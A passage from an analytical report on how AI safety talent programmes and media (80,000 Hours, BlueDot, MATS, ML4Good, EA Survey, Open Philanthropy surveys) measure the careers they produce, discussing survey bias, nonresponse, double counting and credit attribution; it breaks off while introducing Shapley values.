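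In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them had made a criteria-based plan change. One can estimate how many of these changes 80,000 Hours caused by adding up each person's probability of not making the change otherwise. For example, ten people with a 30% probability each count as three changes. The total for all 266 people would be about 80 if everyone were at the 30% minimum, and 266 if everyone were at 100%.

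So the answers imply between about 80 and 266 added changes across all causes, not only AI. If these people overstated 80,000 Hours' role as much as Cotra estimated for the top changes, the range would be 40 to 133. A hundred people who each put the chance at 20% would represent 20 added changes, but none of them would meet the threshold to be counted.

Staff also read the responses for quality and picked out 19 as the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact and another 69 as moderately impressive. Two-thirds of the 266 were in neither group.

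The figure of 266 out of 1,021 is not a conversion rate, because the way the survey recruited respondents makes success look far more common than it is among users in general. 80,000 Hours (2022) invited anyone who had ever interacted with it to respond, and promoted the survey through its newsletter, podcast and advertisements. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, staff also emailed everyone they had advised, people whose plan changes they had already scored, and people they had celebrated in an internal "wins" channel for getting a job with their help. Team leaders wrote personally to people their programmes had influenced. This outreach is a good way to find success stories, but it also means that some of the 266 probably appear in earlier totals. The survey may also have missed some successes, because a coding error hid 14 key questions from a large group of respondents, and not all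 of them will have answered the follow-up email.

The headline total has risen and fallen with the definition:

| Date | What counted | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | A 20% shift in plans | 107 |
| December 2015 | A new intended career that the user believed would do more good | 453 |
| November 2017 | The same | 3,216 |
| December 2022 | A major career decision that the user might not have made otherwise | 604 |

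The 2022 total is less than a fifth of the 2017 total, despite five more years of work. 80,000 Hours estimated that the true figure for 2022 was closer to 2,000, because it hears about only some career changes. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 includes individual stories but no new total.

### Placements, calls and searches

More recently, 80,000 Hours has published figures that measure job placements more directly. It knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, though some of these opportunities were volunteer projects or grants. Users clicked on vacancies 961,519 times that year, or about 6,800 times for each known placement. Staff allow that the true number of placements could be up to three times as high, which would mean one for every 2,300 clicks.

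Clicks are a poor denominator because one applicant may open dozens of vacancies. If the average user clicked on 20 vacancies in a year (an invented figure), about 48,000 people made the clicks, and between one in 340 and one in 110 of them found a position. 80,000 Hours could replace this guess with a count of users, which its new portal for tracking applications should make easier.

The later survey of employers found about 181 placements, more than staff had known of for all of 2024, which supports the suspicion of an undercount. The survey also produced a more useful measure. Among the 45 employers whose answers 80,000 Hours could use, about 21% of the top candidates had come from the job board. Some of them would have seen the same vacancy elsewhere, but employers can use this measure to compare the board with their other sources, which they can't do with a count of clicks. The survey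 also found that the board was sending employers more weak candidates than in 2024 because its traffic had grown, although their median satisfaction stayed at eight out of ten.

Demand for the advising service has grown much faster than the service itself:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Calls per 100 applications | 31 | 25 | 14 |

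Applications rose tenfold in four years, while calls rose less than fivefold and fell slightly after 2022. Staff have since become more selective about which applicants they accept. As with fellowship places, a video that sends people to the service may now change who gets a call without increasing the number of calls. Callers rated the service's usefulness 6 out of 7 on average in 2024, but this rating doesn't measure how many changed jobs.

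The best figures on what followed an advising call are old. Of the 764 people 80,000 Hours advised between 2014 and 2018, excluding the first half of 2017, nine had made a career change with a score of 100 by the end of 2018. This count includes changes that advising only helped bring about and changes that staff only discovered through advising. 80,000 Hours suggested dividing the count by two or three to estimate the effect of advising alone, which gives three to five people. People advised in 2018 had little time to change careers before the count, and staff made these calculations before Cotra's interviews.

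Headhunting offers better evidence about what would have happened otherwise. From 2023 to mid-2025 the service carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements that a search had some effect on, or about one for every 20 searches. In 15 cases from 2025, an employer hired someone whom it wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route. Employers can check this against their own lists of candidates, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone remembering what influenced them years ago. 80,000 Hours says the 15 roles probably wouldn't have been filled otherwise, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because the employers might have hired their second choices.

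The service has since grown. De Santis (2026) reports 187 searches for 79 organisations in the latest quarter and more than 40 people placed since 2025. Those 40 can't be added to the 15, because the periods overlap and "helped place" is a looser standard. In late 2025, hiring managers contacted 647 people they hadn't known about before a search. Contacts can be counted much sooner than hires, so staff can use them to improve the service, but 80,000 Hours hasn't published how many of the 647 got a job.

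### Tracing a change to a podcast or video

The published figures don't divide people by how they first arrived, so nobody outside 80,000 Hours can trace these placements, calls or searches back to a podcast or video. The plan-change records do show what people named as the most important cause, but the published answers have no category for podcasts or videos. In 2018, 21 of 39 people with a score of 10 named the online research and 12 named advising. Of the 13 people with a score of 100 in 2017 and 2018, two named the research, five named advising and four named a conversation with somebody in the community.

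The only video listed as a first contact is a TEDx talk by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. One of 29 people with a score of 10 named it in 2017, and none of 22 did in 2018. For some of those who answered "online promotion", the first contact may also have been video or audio.

80,000 Hours found that almost none of its most valuable career changes had happened without personal contact, either with its staff or with the wider community. That fits the idea that media start people on a career change and personal contact helps them complete it. But the finding may also reflect how staff look for changes, since they follow up with people they have advised and are much less likely to hear about a listener who finds a job on her own.

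The 2017 review comes closest to giving a conversion rate for the website. In September 2017 the site had 162,640 visitors, of whom 3,042 spent at least five minutes on a career review or a profile of a global problem. There were 225 applications for coaching, and 41 people received it. Staff recorded seven career changes with a score of 10 that month, or one for every 23,000 visitors. But the visitors and the people who made these changes were mostly different, because people who reported such a change in 2017 had typically first used the site in 2015, when it had about a third of the traffic. Using a third of the visitors instead gives one change for every 7,700. This still overstates the website's effect, because many of the people whom staff coached had first heard of 80,000 Hours through the effective altruism community.

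There is no equivalent for the podcast. Its subscribers rose from 4,000 to 15,000 in 2018, and staff wrote that they would be surprised if this didn't lead to more career changes with high scores, since many people who had already made such changes were fans of the podcast. This evidence has the same weakness as Abramovitch's poll about Rob Miles, because it starts from people who had already changed careers. The impact survey may also miss people who only listen to the podcast, because staff found in 2019 that appeals to fill it in worked much less well there than in the newsletter.

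The 2022 survey asked how people had first heard of 80,000 Hours, but many respondents seem to have missed the question, possibly because of a software fault. A separate question asked how they had first heard of effective altruism. Among those who answered "other", 80,000 Hours' paid mentions on YouTube channels and in newsletters seemed to be one of the most common sources. This confirms that sponsored media reached some people who later felt the organisation had helped them, but not how many of them changed jobs.

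Individual case studies include details missing from the tables. Michael Page, a lawyer who was giving away part of his income, had discovered effective altruism through press coverage. He left law because of an 80,000 Hours article and later became an AI policy adviser at OpenAI. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought forward his move into direct work by two years. Habiba Islam listened to the podcast, especially an episode with the philosopher Toby Ord, before taking an administrative job supporting two research institutes at Oxford. She had also known about 80,000 Hours since 2011, and both the organisation and one of its founders had encouraged her to apply. The episode plausibly helped, but nobody could say how much.

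80,000 Hours may soon know more about its podcast's impact. In August 2026 it advertised for someone to take on projects that "currently fall between the cracks", and its first example was evaluating the impact of episodes.

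## Counting graduates who work in AI safety

Staff at a course or fellowship can check what everyone who took part is doing instead of waiting to hear about career changes. They can survey alumni, who know best what they are doing, but many don't reply. Staff can also search LinkedIn and personal websites, which doesn't require alumni to respond. However, these searches miss people who post little about themselves, and staff can't tell from a job title such as "research engineer" whether someone works on safety.

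Universities often use both methods. Providence College's *Graduate First Destination Outcomes* covers 294 people who finished graduate programmes between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Survey responses provided 66 outcomes, and staff confirmed another 126 through LinkedIn and other sources. The college publishes the resulting "knowledge rate" of 65% beside its results, so readers can see that outcomes for about a third of the graduates are unknown. Few AI safety programmes publish an equivalent figure.

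### BlueDot's 2022 alignment course

BlueDot Impact used both methods to study its 2022 alignment course, which drew 450 applications and led to 342 offers. Staff estimated from application forms, CVs and LinkedIn profiles that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In January 2024 they surveyed the alumni and searched online for signs of "AI safety-motivated work". They concluded that 123 people were working on AI safety roughly full-time, 105 more than at the start.

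They then divided the 105 by the plans people had described when they applied. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner and do better work in them.

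The application forms make this stronger than a survey alone, because staff could check what people had planned before the course instead of asking them to remember. But the value of the course depends heavily on how much sooner the 85 entered the field, which BlueDot doesn't estimate. The course added about 21 years of work if it brought each of them forward by three months, or 85 years if it brought them forward by a year. The 20 redirected people could have contributed at most about 40 years in total by January 2024, although that total will keep growing for as long as they stay in the field.

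BlueDot gives the 123 as 37% of 342, but it is 36%. A denominator of about 332 would produce 37%, so ten people may have turned down their offers, or the percentage may be a mistake. More importantly, 342 is the number of offers, not the number of people who took the course. In 2022 BlueDot didn't know who attended each session, so it has no reliable count of those who finished. If 17% dropped out, as on the March 2024 course, and none of them later entered the field, the rate among those who finished would be 43%.

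At £440 a student, 342 students would have cost about £150,000. The cost of each result depends on which people count:

| People counted | Number | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working in the field in 2024 | 123 | £1,200 |
| The increase since the course began | 105 | £1,400 |
| Those BlueDot judged the course had redirected | 20 | £7,500 |
| A bare majority of those 20 | 11 | £13,700 |

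The last row is included because BlueDot wrote that "most" of the 20 would not otherwise be in the field, but its conclusion credited the course with all 20. Even £13,700 would be cheap for an additional full-time safety worker, but that figure covers only BlueDot's costs. Some of these people will have gone on to fellowships that cost far more than £440 a place, and a funder estimating the full cost of a new safety worker would need to include those too.

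### The 25% claim

The 2022 study can't be the basis for BlueDot's claim that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, because BlueDot counted those alumni after about two years and didn't report how many had moved in the first six months. BlueDot doesn't appear to have published another study that could support the claim.

BlueDot Impact's other figures are hard to reconcile with a 25% rate for all alumni. It says on its *Technical AI Safety* course page that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, "with 100s now working on making AI go well". A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, but "100s" suggests fewer than 1,000, or less than 10%. The organisation also says on its home page that only a few thousand people worldwide are working to make AI go well, so 2,500 graduates would make up a large part of the field.

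Both statements could still be true. "Graduates" may mean only people who completed a course, and "impactful roles" may include biosecurity jobs, part-time work or jobs that people have since left. The 25% may also cover only recent courses, or only people who answered a survey. Suppose 1,000 people graduate, 200 reply to a survey and 50 of those have found a role. Those 50 are 25% of respondents but only 5% of graduates, and the outcomes of the 800 who did not reply are unknown.

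### The half of MATS alumni who didn't reply

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied (46%), which implies about 157 alumni in total. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (getting AI systems to do what people intend, and limiting the harm if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which brings the total to the headline figure of 78%.

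Nothing is known about the other 85, but the true rate must lie between two limits:

lowest rate = response rate × rate among respondents

highest rate = lowest rate + share who did not reply

The lowest rate assumes that none of the people who didn't reply work in the field, and the highest assumes that they all do.

| Definition | Among respondents | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
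| Job or internship in alignment or control | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| The same, plus independent research | 78% | 36% | 90% |

Neither extreme is likely. If people who didn't reply were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the overall rate on the broader definition would be 57%. The true figure is probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. However, some alumni may not have replied because they were too busy with safety jobs.

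Only one of the 72 people in the main results described their work as AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Several more alumni replied in September 2024 or later, and at least two of them worked on capabilities. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that people who replied late had different careers from those who replied promptly.

MATS recognised that the survey was incomplete. It said it was separately researching where each alumnus worked, since that is usually public, and would share the results. Its more recent statement that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security may come from that research, but MATS does not appear to have published the method. In the comments on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Kidd cited the 2024 survey and said that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, which it does not appear to have published yet.

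### Who counts as working in AI safety

Counting the 29% of respondents who were doing independent research raises the share working in AI safety from half to more than three-quarters. Independent research can be a well-funded project with a clear agenda or something a person does between job applications. One alumnus told MATS that they had been applying for AI safety positions "for years now" and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Fifty-four per cent of respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. That is at most about 25 of the 72 respondents, or 35%.

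Other cases are harder to classify. One respondent was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Another was working on a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and had just finished an introductory fellowship elsewhere. MATS let people classify themselves. According to MATS, the alumni who chose "capabilities" included someone on Anthropic's pretraining team, but also someone working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, whom many people would have put under safety.

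MATS also had to correct its figure for capabilities work. It first reported 7%, or five people, but two of them hadn't finished the programme in time to be part of the survey. Two of the other three had replied late. The published figure of 1.4% excludes these late replies, and including them raises it to 4.1%.

Results from a shorter follow-up also depend on the definition used. Some MATS fellows stay on for an extension phase to continue their research. About five months after the spring 2024 extension, MATS found that 61% of fellows were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work, so a programme could accurately advertise either 61% or 83%. BlueDot's 36% isn't directly comparable with the 78% from MATS, because BlueDot's "roughly full-time" is closer to the stricter definition and MATS takes people who are much further along.

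The 2024 survey is less informative about what MATS changed. Of the alumni who had got through a first interview, 8% said MATS had not contributed to their progress. Seventy-eight per cent of respondents (coincidentally the same as the headline figure) said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS doesn't separate the two answers, although "possibly" could mean only a small chance. Ten per cent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Thirty per cent said they would have taken part without any stipend, which suggests that many were already strongly committed to the work.

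### The 2025 MATS survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. The results appear in the same collection of analyses as the 2026 selection data and should be read with the same care. Of the 123 respondents, 106 came from the cohorts covered by the analysis. The analysis gives no response rate and includes the caveat that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part.

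The employment figures are unusable. The cohorts in the table add up to about 101 of 106 respondents (95%) working at an AI safety organisation, but the share in the commentary is "50–80%+". The table also implies that 86 of the 106 worked at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. In the latest cohort, all 18 respondents are listed at a frontier lab and 17 of them also at a safety organisation. Perhaps the analysts counted safety teams at AI companies in both columns, or treated any answer about an employer as a yes.

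The publication and funding columns look more believable, and they show how much the follow-up date matters. This table combines neighbouring cohorts because some had only four to six respondents. A number ending in .1 marks an extension phase, and MATS assigned people to the latest phase they attended.

| Cohorts | Respondents | Published since MATS | Paper at a leading conference | Received funding since MATS |
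|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 5.1 | 20 | 85% | 50% | 90% |
| 6.0 and 6.1 | 23 | 74% | 43% | 65% |
| 7.0 and 7.1 | 30 | 73% | 30% | 30% |
| 8.0 and 8.1 | 33 | 36% | 18% | 21% |

Recent MATS cohorts had less time to publish and raise money before they were surveyed, so their lower results don't show that the programme has become worse at producing researchers. Going by the numbering, cohort 8.0 was the summer 2025 programme, so its fellows answered just after finishing, or even before, while those from the earliest cohorts had had about two years. The earlier results may also be too high if alumni who had lost touch with the field were the least likely to reply. Comparing cohorts fairly would require surveying each one at the same interval, say 18 months after the programme, and following up with people who didn't respond.

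MATS also asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was an increase in research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger CV had 30, professional connections 24 and a reference from a mentor 21. The commentary says that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, which is true only if those last three answers are added together. That grouping isn't unreasonable, but respondents could apparently give several answers, so the combined 75 mentions may come from far fewer than 75 people.

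### Counting the same person twice

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and the fellowship at GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI). Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
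|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Thomas-Walters dates this work to January 2024, which is almost certainly too early. Only about 157 people had completed MATS by the end of summer 2023, but Clay found 218 MATS profiles and estimates that his data cover only some of the alumni.

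Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a fellowship is a mixture of career funding and mentorship, and that some people need six months of it instead of three. Anyone counting outcomes has to decide whether a further fellowship is a success. Counting it as one makes a fifth of ERA's fellows successes before they have found a job, but not counting it makes ERA look worse, even though a good early programme might be expected to lead to further fellowships.

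Claire Dennis, a policy researcher, is a real example of someone two programmes could each count, like Karin. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, she was an ERA fellow in 2023, then a research scholar at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. An outdated alumni list further down the same page still places her at GovAI. The list names 27 of more than 200 fellows. ERA chose them to show where alumni work, so the list can't be used to estimate how many left the field.

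The counts for the nine programmes in Clay's table add up to 665, 18 more than his total of 647, presumably because some people appear under two fellowships. But he also lists at least 43 links between pairs of these programmes, including 13 between GovAI and ERA. Even if some people did three fellowships, 43 links would produce more than 18 extra entries, so the dataset probably still contains duplicates or lists some people under only one of their programmes.

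Clay's preliminary estimate was that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. He relied on AI tools and his own judgement, and when a commenter asked for his definition, he said he had been "eyeballing it a bit". His figure is close to the MATS one, but the two aren't independent. MATS alumni make up a third of his data, and people who have left AI safety may be less likely both to mention an old fellowship on LinkedIn and to answer a survey. Clay also estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside their safety teams. Some people would consider those careers a downside of the programmes.

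Counting only new entrants is one way to avoid crediting a programme with people who were already in the field. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned, takes this approach, focusing on the rate at which the camp produces "net-new" researchers. Two programmes could still both claim the same new researcher.

### Programmes that publish more, and less

ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, has assessed its impact more thoroughly than most. In 2026 it published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. In comments on the audit, staff said they had chosen their outcome measures before surveying alumni, reported the response rate, tried to estimate outcomes for people who didn't reply, and calculated the full cost of each outcome. They had no comparison group of rejected applicants but planned to include one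 for the next cohort.

Estimating outcomes for people who didn't reply gives a single figure instead of the wide range in the MATS example, but it requires an assumption about how they differ from people who did. Staff can test the assumption by looking up a random sample of nonrespondents on LinkedIn. Choosing the measures in advance also matters, because staff who can choose between "full-time" and "some safety-related work" after seeing the answers will be tempted to pick the larger number.

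A full cost is useful only with a reliable count to go with it. An ML4Good bootcamp costs about €30,000 for around 20 people, or €1,500 each. If one participant in five moved into AI safety work, each move would cost €7,500, and if one in 20 did, €30,000. (Both rates are invented.)

The research programme LASR Labs, by contrast, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it has not published an impact report. Talos, which focuses on placing people in jobs, claims 70% in a donation appeal. Talos does give the underlying numbers, 58 out of 83, so readers can work out how much the rate would change if a few cases were wrong.

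### Which graduates came from media

None of these counts shows how many graduates started with a video, podcast or book. LinkedIn profiles don't show this either, because people list their fellowships but not the videos they watched. To measure it, a programme has to ask participants how they got started, keep the answers, and match them to what those people are doing years later.

In BlueDot's 2022 study, 103 of the 123 people working on AI safety in 2024 had already been working in the field or wanted to when they applied. Something had therefore interested them before BlueDot did. It may have been a friend or a university group for many and a YouTube channel for others, but the study doesn't record the source. BlueDot also doesn't report how many of the 342 had wanted an AI safety career at the start, so we can't compare their chances with those of people who hadn't.

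A programme that asks participants how they heard about it can still easily miss the influence of media. In *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May*, a project manager says they learned most of what they knew about AI safety from books, articles and podcasts, and first saw AI governance as a possible career in the 80,000 Hours book. They then found the bootcamp on the 80,000 Hours job board. If ML4Good had asked only where they heard about the bootcamp, the correct answer would have been the job board.

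Nobody appears to have published a table showing the later jobs of everyone who came to a programme from a particular channel. BlueDot's breakdown of its March 2024 course comes closest, but it stops at attendance and final projects. 80,000 Hours has published data on how some people with high-scoring career changes first heard of it, but the data leave out everyone else who arrived the same way.

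BlueDot could produce such a table by matching old application forms to a new search of alumni profiles. A single course would have too few participants. If 11 had come from Rational Animations and four of them now worked in AI safety, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 69%. With 200 participants from one channel and the same proportion working in the field, the range would narrow to about 30% to 43%. Two hundred people is 2% of BlueDot's alumni, so BlueDot may already have enough alumni from its largest media sources to try this.

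## Asking people in the field what brought them in

Tracking viewers until they take jobs requires years of record-keeping. It is quicker to ask people who already work on AI safety, or belong to the communities around it, what brought them there. This doesn't require a list of viewers, and respondents can name several influences, such as a video, a friend and a fellowship. Several surveys have done this, but the best-documented ones mostly reached effective altruists and people already known to a large funder.

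### The 2024 EA Survey

The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey for people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. In 2024 it had 2,078 respondents. 80,000 Hours cites the results as evidence that it is still one of the main ways into the movement. Three of the questions asked about influences:

| Question | Answers allowed | Named 80,000 Hours | Named a personal contact |
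|---|---|---|---|
| Where did you first hear of effective altruism? | One | 15.8% | 17.9% |
| What was important for getting involved? | Any number | 59.2% | 45% |
| What had the largest positive influence on your ability to have an impact in the last 12 months? | Any number | 34.1% | 42.3% |

80,000 Hours quotes the 59% and the 34% in its review, but doesn't mention that the 34% covers only a 12-month period. Someone who got involved because of its website in 2018 and has hardly looked at it since would count towards the 59% but not the 34%. The 34% also combines the website, podcast, job board and advising service. About 15% of men and 10% of women named the podcast.

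The share naming 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved rose from about 20% in 2014 to 50.7% in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. The wording and the list of options have changed over the years, but probably not enough to explain a rise this large.

Books, articles and blog posts account for 12.7% of the answers about how people first heard of effective altruism. Another 136 people first heard of it on a podcast, and half of them named *Making Sense*, a general-interest show hosted by the writer Sam Harris. Only 2% of men and 0.4% of women named a video other than a TED talk.

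These figures describe effective altruists, many of whom don't work on AI. About a third of respondents said GiveWell, best known for recommending global health charities, was important for getting involved. People who work on AI safety but don't consider themselves effective altruists probably wouldn't take the survey, and they may be getting more common. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that many more people came to the field through effective altruism before 2023, whereas newcomers now often encounter AI safety directly.

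The results also depend on who advertises the survey. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents reached it through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the share naming 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved falls from 59% to 53%, and the share who first heard of effective altruism there falls from 15.8% to 11.5%. Excluding them may overcorrect, since people who follow 80,000 Hours are also more likely to have been influenced by it. The blog Astral Codex Ten also promoted the survey, and excluding the people it sent lowers the blog's own figure from 25% to 17%.

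A survey that reaches people through fewer channels can be skewed much further. In a comment under *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, someone who had worked on an AI Safety Support survey estimated from the timing of responses that half of them came from Rob Miles's audience. Any question about influential YouTubers would have been heavily biased in Miles's favor.

### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

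Open Philanthropy chose its respondents much more carefully. In autumn 2020 it surveyed people who were doing or considering *longtermist* work, which aims to improve the long-run future, for example by reducing risks from AI or engineered pandemics. Its staff and advisers picked 242 people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable, and offered each $200 to answer questions for two or three hours. About 90% (217 people) did so. Those who didn't reply can therefore have changed the results only a little, but the sample excludes everyone the staff and advisers didn't know or didn't rate highly.

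The survey began with an open question that asked respondents to think of things that had increased the good they expected to do, then choose the four most important. They gave 867 answers, including general ones such as a supportive family. About 38% of the answers named a specific person, organisation, piece of content or meeting place. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose divides these specific answers into roughly 40% for organisations, 30% for individuals the respondents had dealt with directly, 15% for content such as books and blogs, and 10% for groups and forums. Content therefore made up about 6% of all answers.

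A later part of the survey asked about 34 influences by name. Content received 20% to 30% of the credit given to those influences, depending on the measure. Its share in the open question was 6%, mostly because the total there also included general answers and individuals. Without those, its share rises to about 23%.

Prompting did change the ranking of particular organisations. Open Philanthropy came first or second when its name was on the list, but 13th or 15th when respondents had to name it themselves. Respondents knew that it was running the survey and that it could see who had written each answer, and many may have hoped for its funding. Its staff advised readers to mostly ignore its high ranking. Local effective altruism groups came first or tied for first in the open questions, but fourth or seventh on the list.

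Rose found that 80,000 Hours, effective altruism groups and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer were among the influences that scored well on every measure in the survey. Some authors' writing seemed to have mattered as much as whole organisations. The survey's list of 34 influences appears to have missed little. The most notable omission was the blog Wait But Why, which was important to a few people.

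### The 2023 successor

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey in 2023. Respondents included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, along with promising people early in their careers. They listed the four most important influences on their careers without a prompt. Bergal reports the results for 329 people, including these:

| Influence | People who listed it | Share |
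|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online, a forerunner of BlueDot's current courses | 5 | 2% |

The full table also has rows for MacAskill, Singer, Bostrom, Toby Ord, Scott Alexander and the blog Cold Takes. Together with Yudkowsky, they received 106 mentions. If everyone listed four influences, those mentions would be 8% of the total, close to the 6% for all content in 2020.

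No YouTube channel or podcast has its own row in the table. The smallest count is five, so Miles probably had fewer mentions than that, unless Bergal put them in a broader category. Everyone in Abramovitch's poll named Miles first, but that poll was only about YouTubers, and people can like a channel without ranking it among the four main influences on their career. Bergal does include Miles in her list of influential creators. She also thinks that a few pieces of content account for most of the influence and that most creators shouldn't expect much reach, whereas programmes and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good.

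She uses the survey to argue that funding this kind of work changes careers, because 60% of respondents listed a programme or organisation that her team was funding. She warns that the sample came partly from organisations that do such work, and that respondents may have had Coefficient Giving's grantees in mind because Coefficient Giving was asking. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* omits these warnings and reports the result as "over 60%" of several hundred people "in the field", although some of them had not yet entered it.

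*Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* announced a survey that asked people engaged with AI safety where they had first come across the subject. The answers would have been closer to what a funder of videos needs, but the organisers, who expected about 100 responses, don't appear to have published them.

### Why a popular answer can come from a poor source

Like Abramovitch's poll, these surveys estimate how likely people in the field are to name a source, or P(source | field). A conversion rate is the reverse, P(field | source). Bayes' rule connects the two:

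P(field | source) = P(source | field) × P(field) ÷ P(source)

Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 100 million work in the field. A hundred of them name a large YouTube channel and another hundred name a small forum. The channel has reached two million people and the forum 20,000. For simplicity, assume that workers name a source whenever they were part of its audience.

| Invented figures | Large channel | Small forum |
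|---|---|---|
| Share of the field that names it | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the population that is in the field | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Share of the population in its audience | 2% | 0.02% |
| Share of its audience that enters the field | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |

For the channel, the calculation is 0.10 × 0.00001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.00005. Both sources have the same share of survey responses, but the forum's conversion rate is 100 times as high because its audience is a hundredth of the size.

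The same problem affects the comparison in the 2023 survey between 80,000 Hours, which had 66 mentions, and the online course, which had five. The 80,000 Hours website received 4.6 million visits in 2022, while BlueDot offered 342 places on its alignment course that year. That is roughly one mention for every 70,000 visits, compared with one for every 70 places. Many visits came from the same people, and some of those who mentioned the course may have taken it in another year, but correcting for this would hardly close a thousandfold gap.

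A source with a higher rate isn't necessarily a better use of money. If the invented channel and forum cost the same, they are equally good value, because each produced 100 people in the field, even though the channel had two million viewers. The forum's higher rate also doesn't mean that it is 100 times as persuasive, because Bayes' rule doesn't remove any selection effect.

### Memory, missing people and old media

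People often answer these surveys years after the events they describe. Respondents to the 2020 survey had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015 on average. A staff member at Open Philanthropy looked closely at 50 responses and found that about a fifth were inconsistent. These people had listed an organisation, work or forum among the four most important things in their lives, but when later asked to choose from influences of that kind, they preferred one they hadn't listed. These inconsistencies occurred within a single survey, so answers might differ even more from one year to the next.

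Some sources are also easier to remember than others. A reader can probably name the book that first worried her about AI, but she is less likely to remember the short clip that prompted YouTube to recommend an interview, which then led her to the book. Self-reports are therefore likely to favour long works and memorable conversations over brief, repeated exposure, which is how many people encounter online video.

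Surveys of people in the field also leave out those who decided against joining or later left. Suppose two videos each bring ten people into AI safety, but one also puts off 30 viewers who would otherwise have joined. Both videos would get the same score in the survey. Rose describes the 2020 data as mainly about success stories, and expects them to contain less information about influences that put people off. If a source attracts many people who leave after a year, it will also look better in a survey taken before they leave than in one taken after.

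The lag is a particular problem for anyone deciding which media to fund now. Most of the influences in the 2020 survey date from 2015 to 2018, and the 2023 survey mainly covers 2020 to 2022. MATS had barely started in that later period, so its 2% is a poor measure of its influence now. Open Philanthropy's staff thought people often took two to four years to go from first hearing of the ideas to being involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. On that schedule, a survey wouldn't properly capture the first AI in Context video, from July 2025, until between 2027 and 2029. The wait may be getting shorter. According to a reply in the comments on Bergal's post, many people take less than a year to go from getting engaged to doing useful work.

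Grouping respondents by the year they got involved shows how sources of first contact change over time. According to Rethink Priorities, podcasts were the first contact for 15.2% of people who got involved in effective altruism in 2020, but the 2024 survey found a drop in the most recent groups. A funder who relied on the 2020 figure would have backed podcasts near their peak. But the newest groups are hard to compare with older ones, because many people who joined in 2015 and lost interest had stopped answering surveys long before 2024.

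### Dividing the credit for one career

Most people in these surveys name several influences. Tomas, another fictional engineer, first hears about AI risk in a Rational Animations video. He then gets career advice from 80,000 Hours, takes a BlueDot course, becomes a MATS fellow and finds a safety job. The rules for crediting applicants to sources also apply to his career. Under full credit, each of the four organizations is credited with his whole career. Under first contact, only Rational Animations is credited, under last contact only MATS is, and under equal shares each gets a quarter.

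The EA Survey's figure of 59% for 80,000 Hours counts each choice in full, however many factors a respondent chose. Respondents who chose at least one factor chose 3.73 on average, so the percentages for all factors add up to about 373%. 80,000 Hours received about 16% of all choices. In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy sometimes split credit equally between sources. For example, when a respondent credited advice from 80,000 Hours, staff usually gave half the credit to the organisation and half to the individual adviser.

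All four rules ignore how much difference each source made. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, tries to include it. One adds the sources one at a time, records how much each raises the chance of the outcome when it joins, and averages over every possible order. With a channel and a course there are only two orders:

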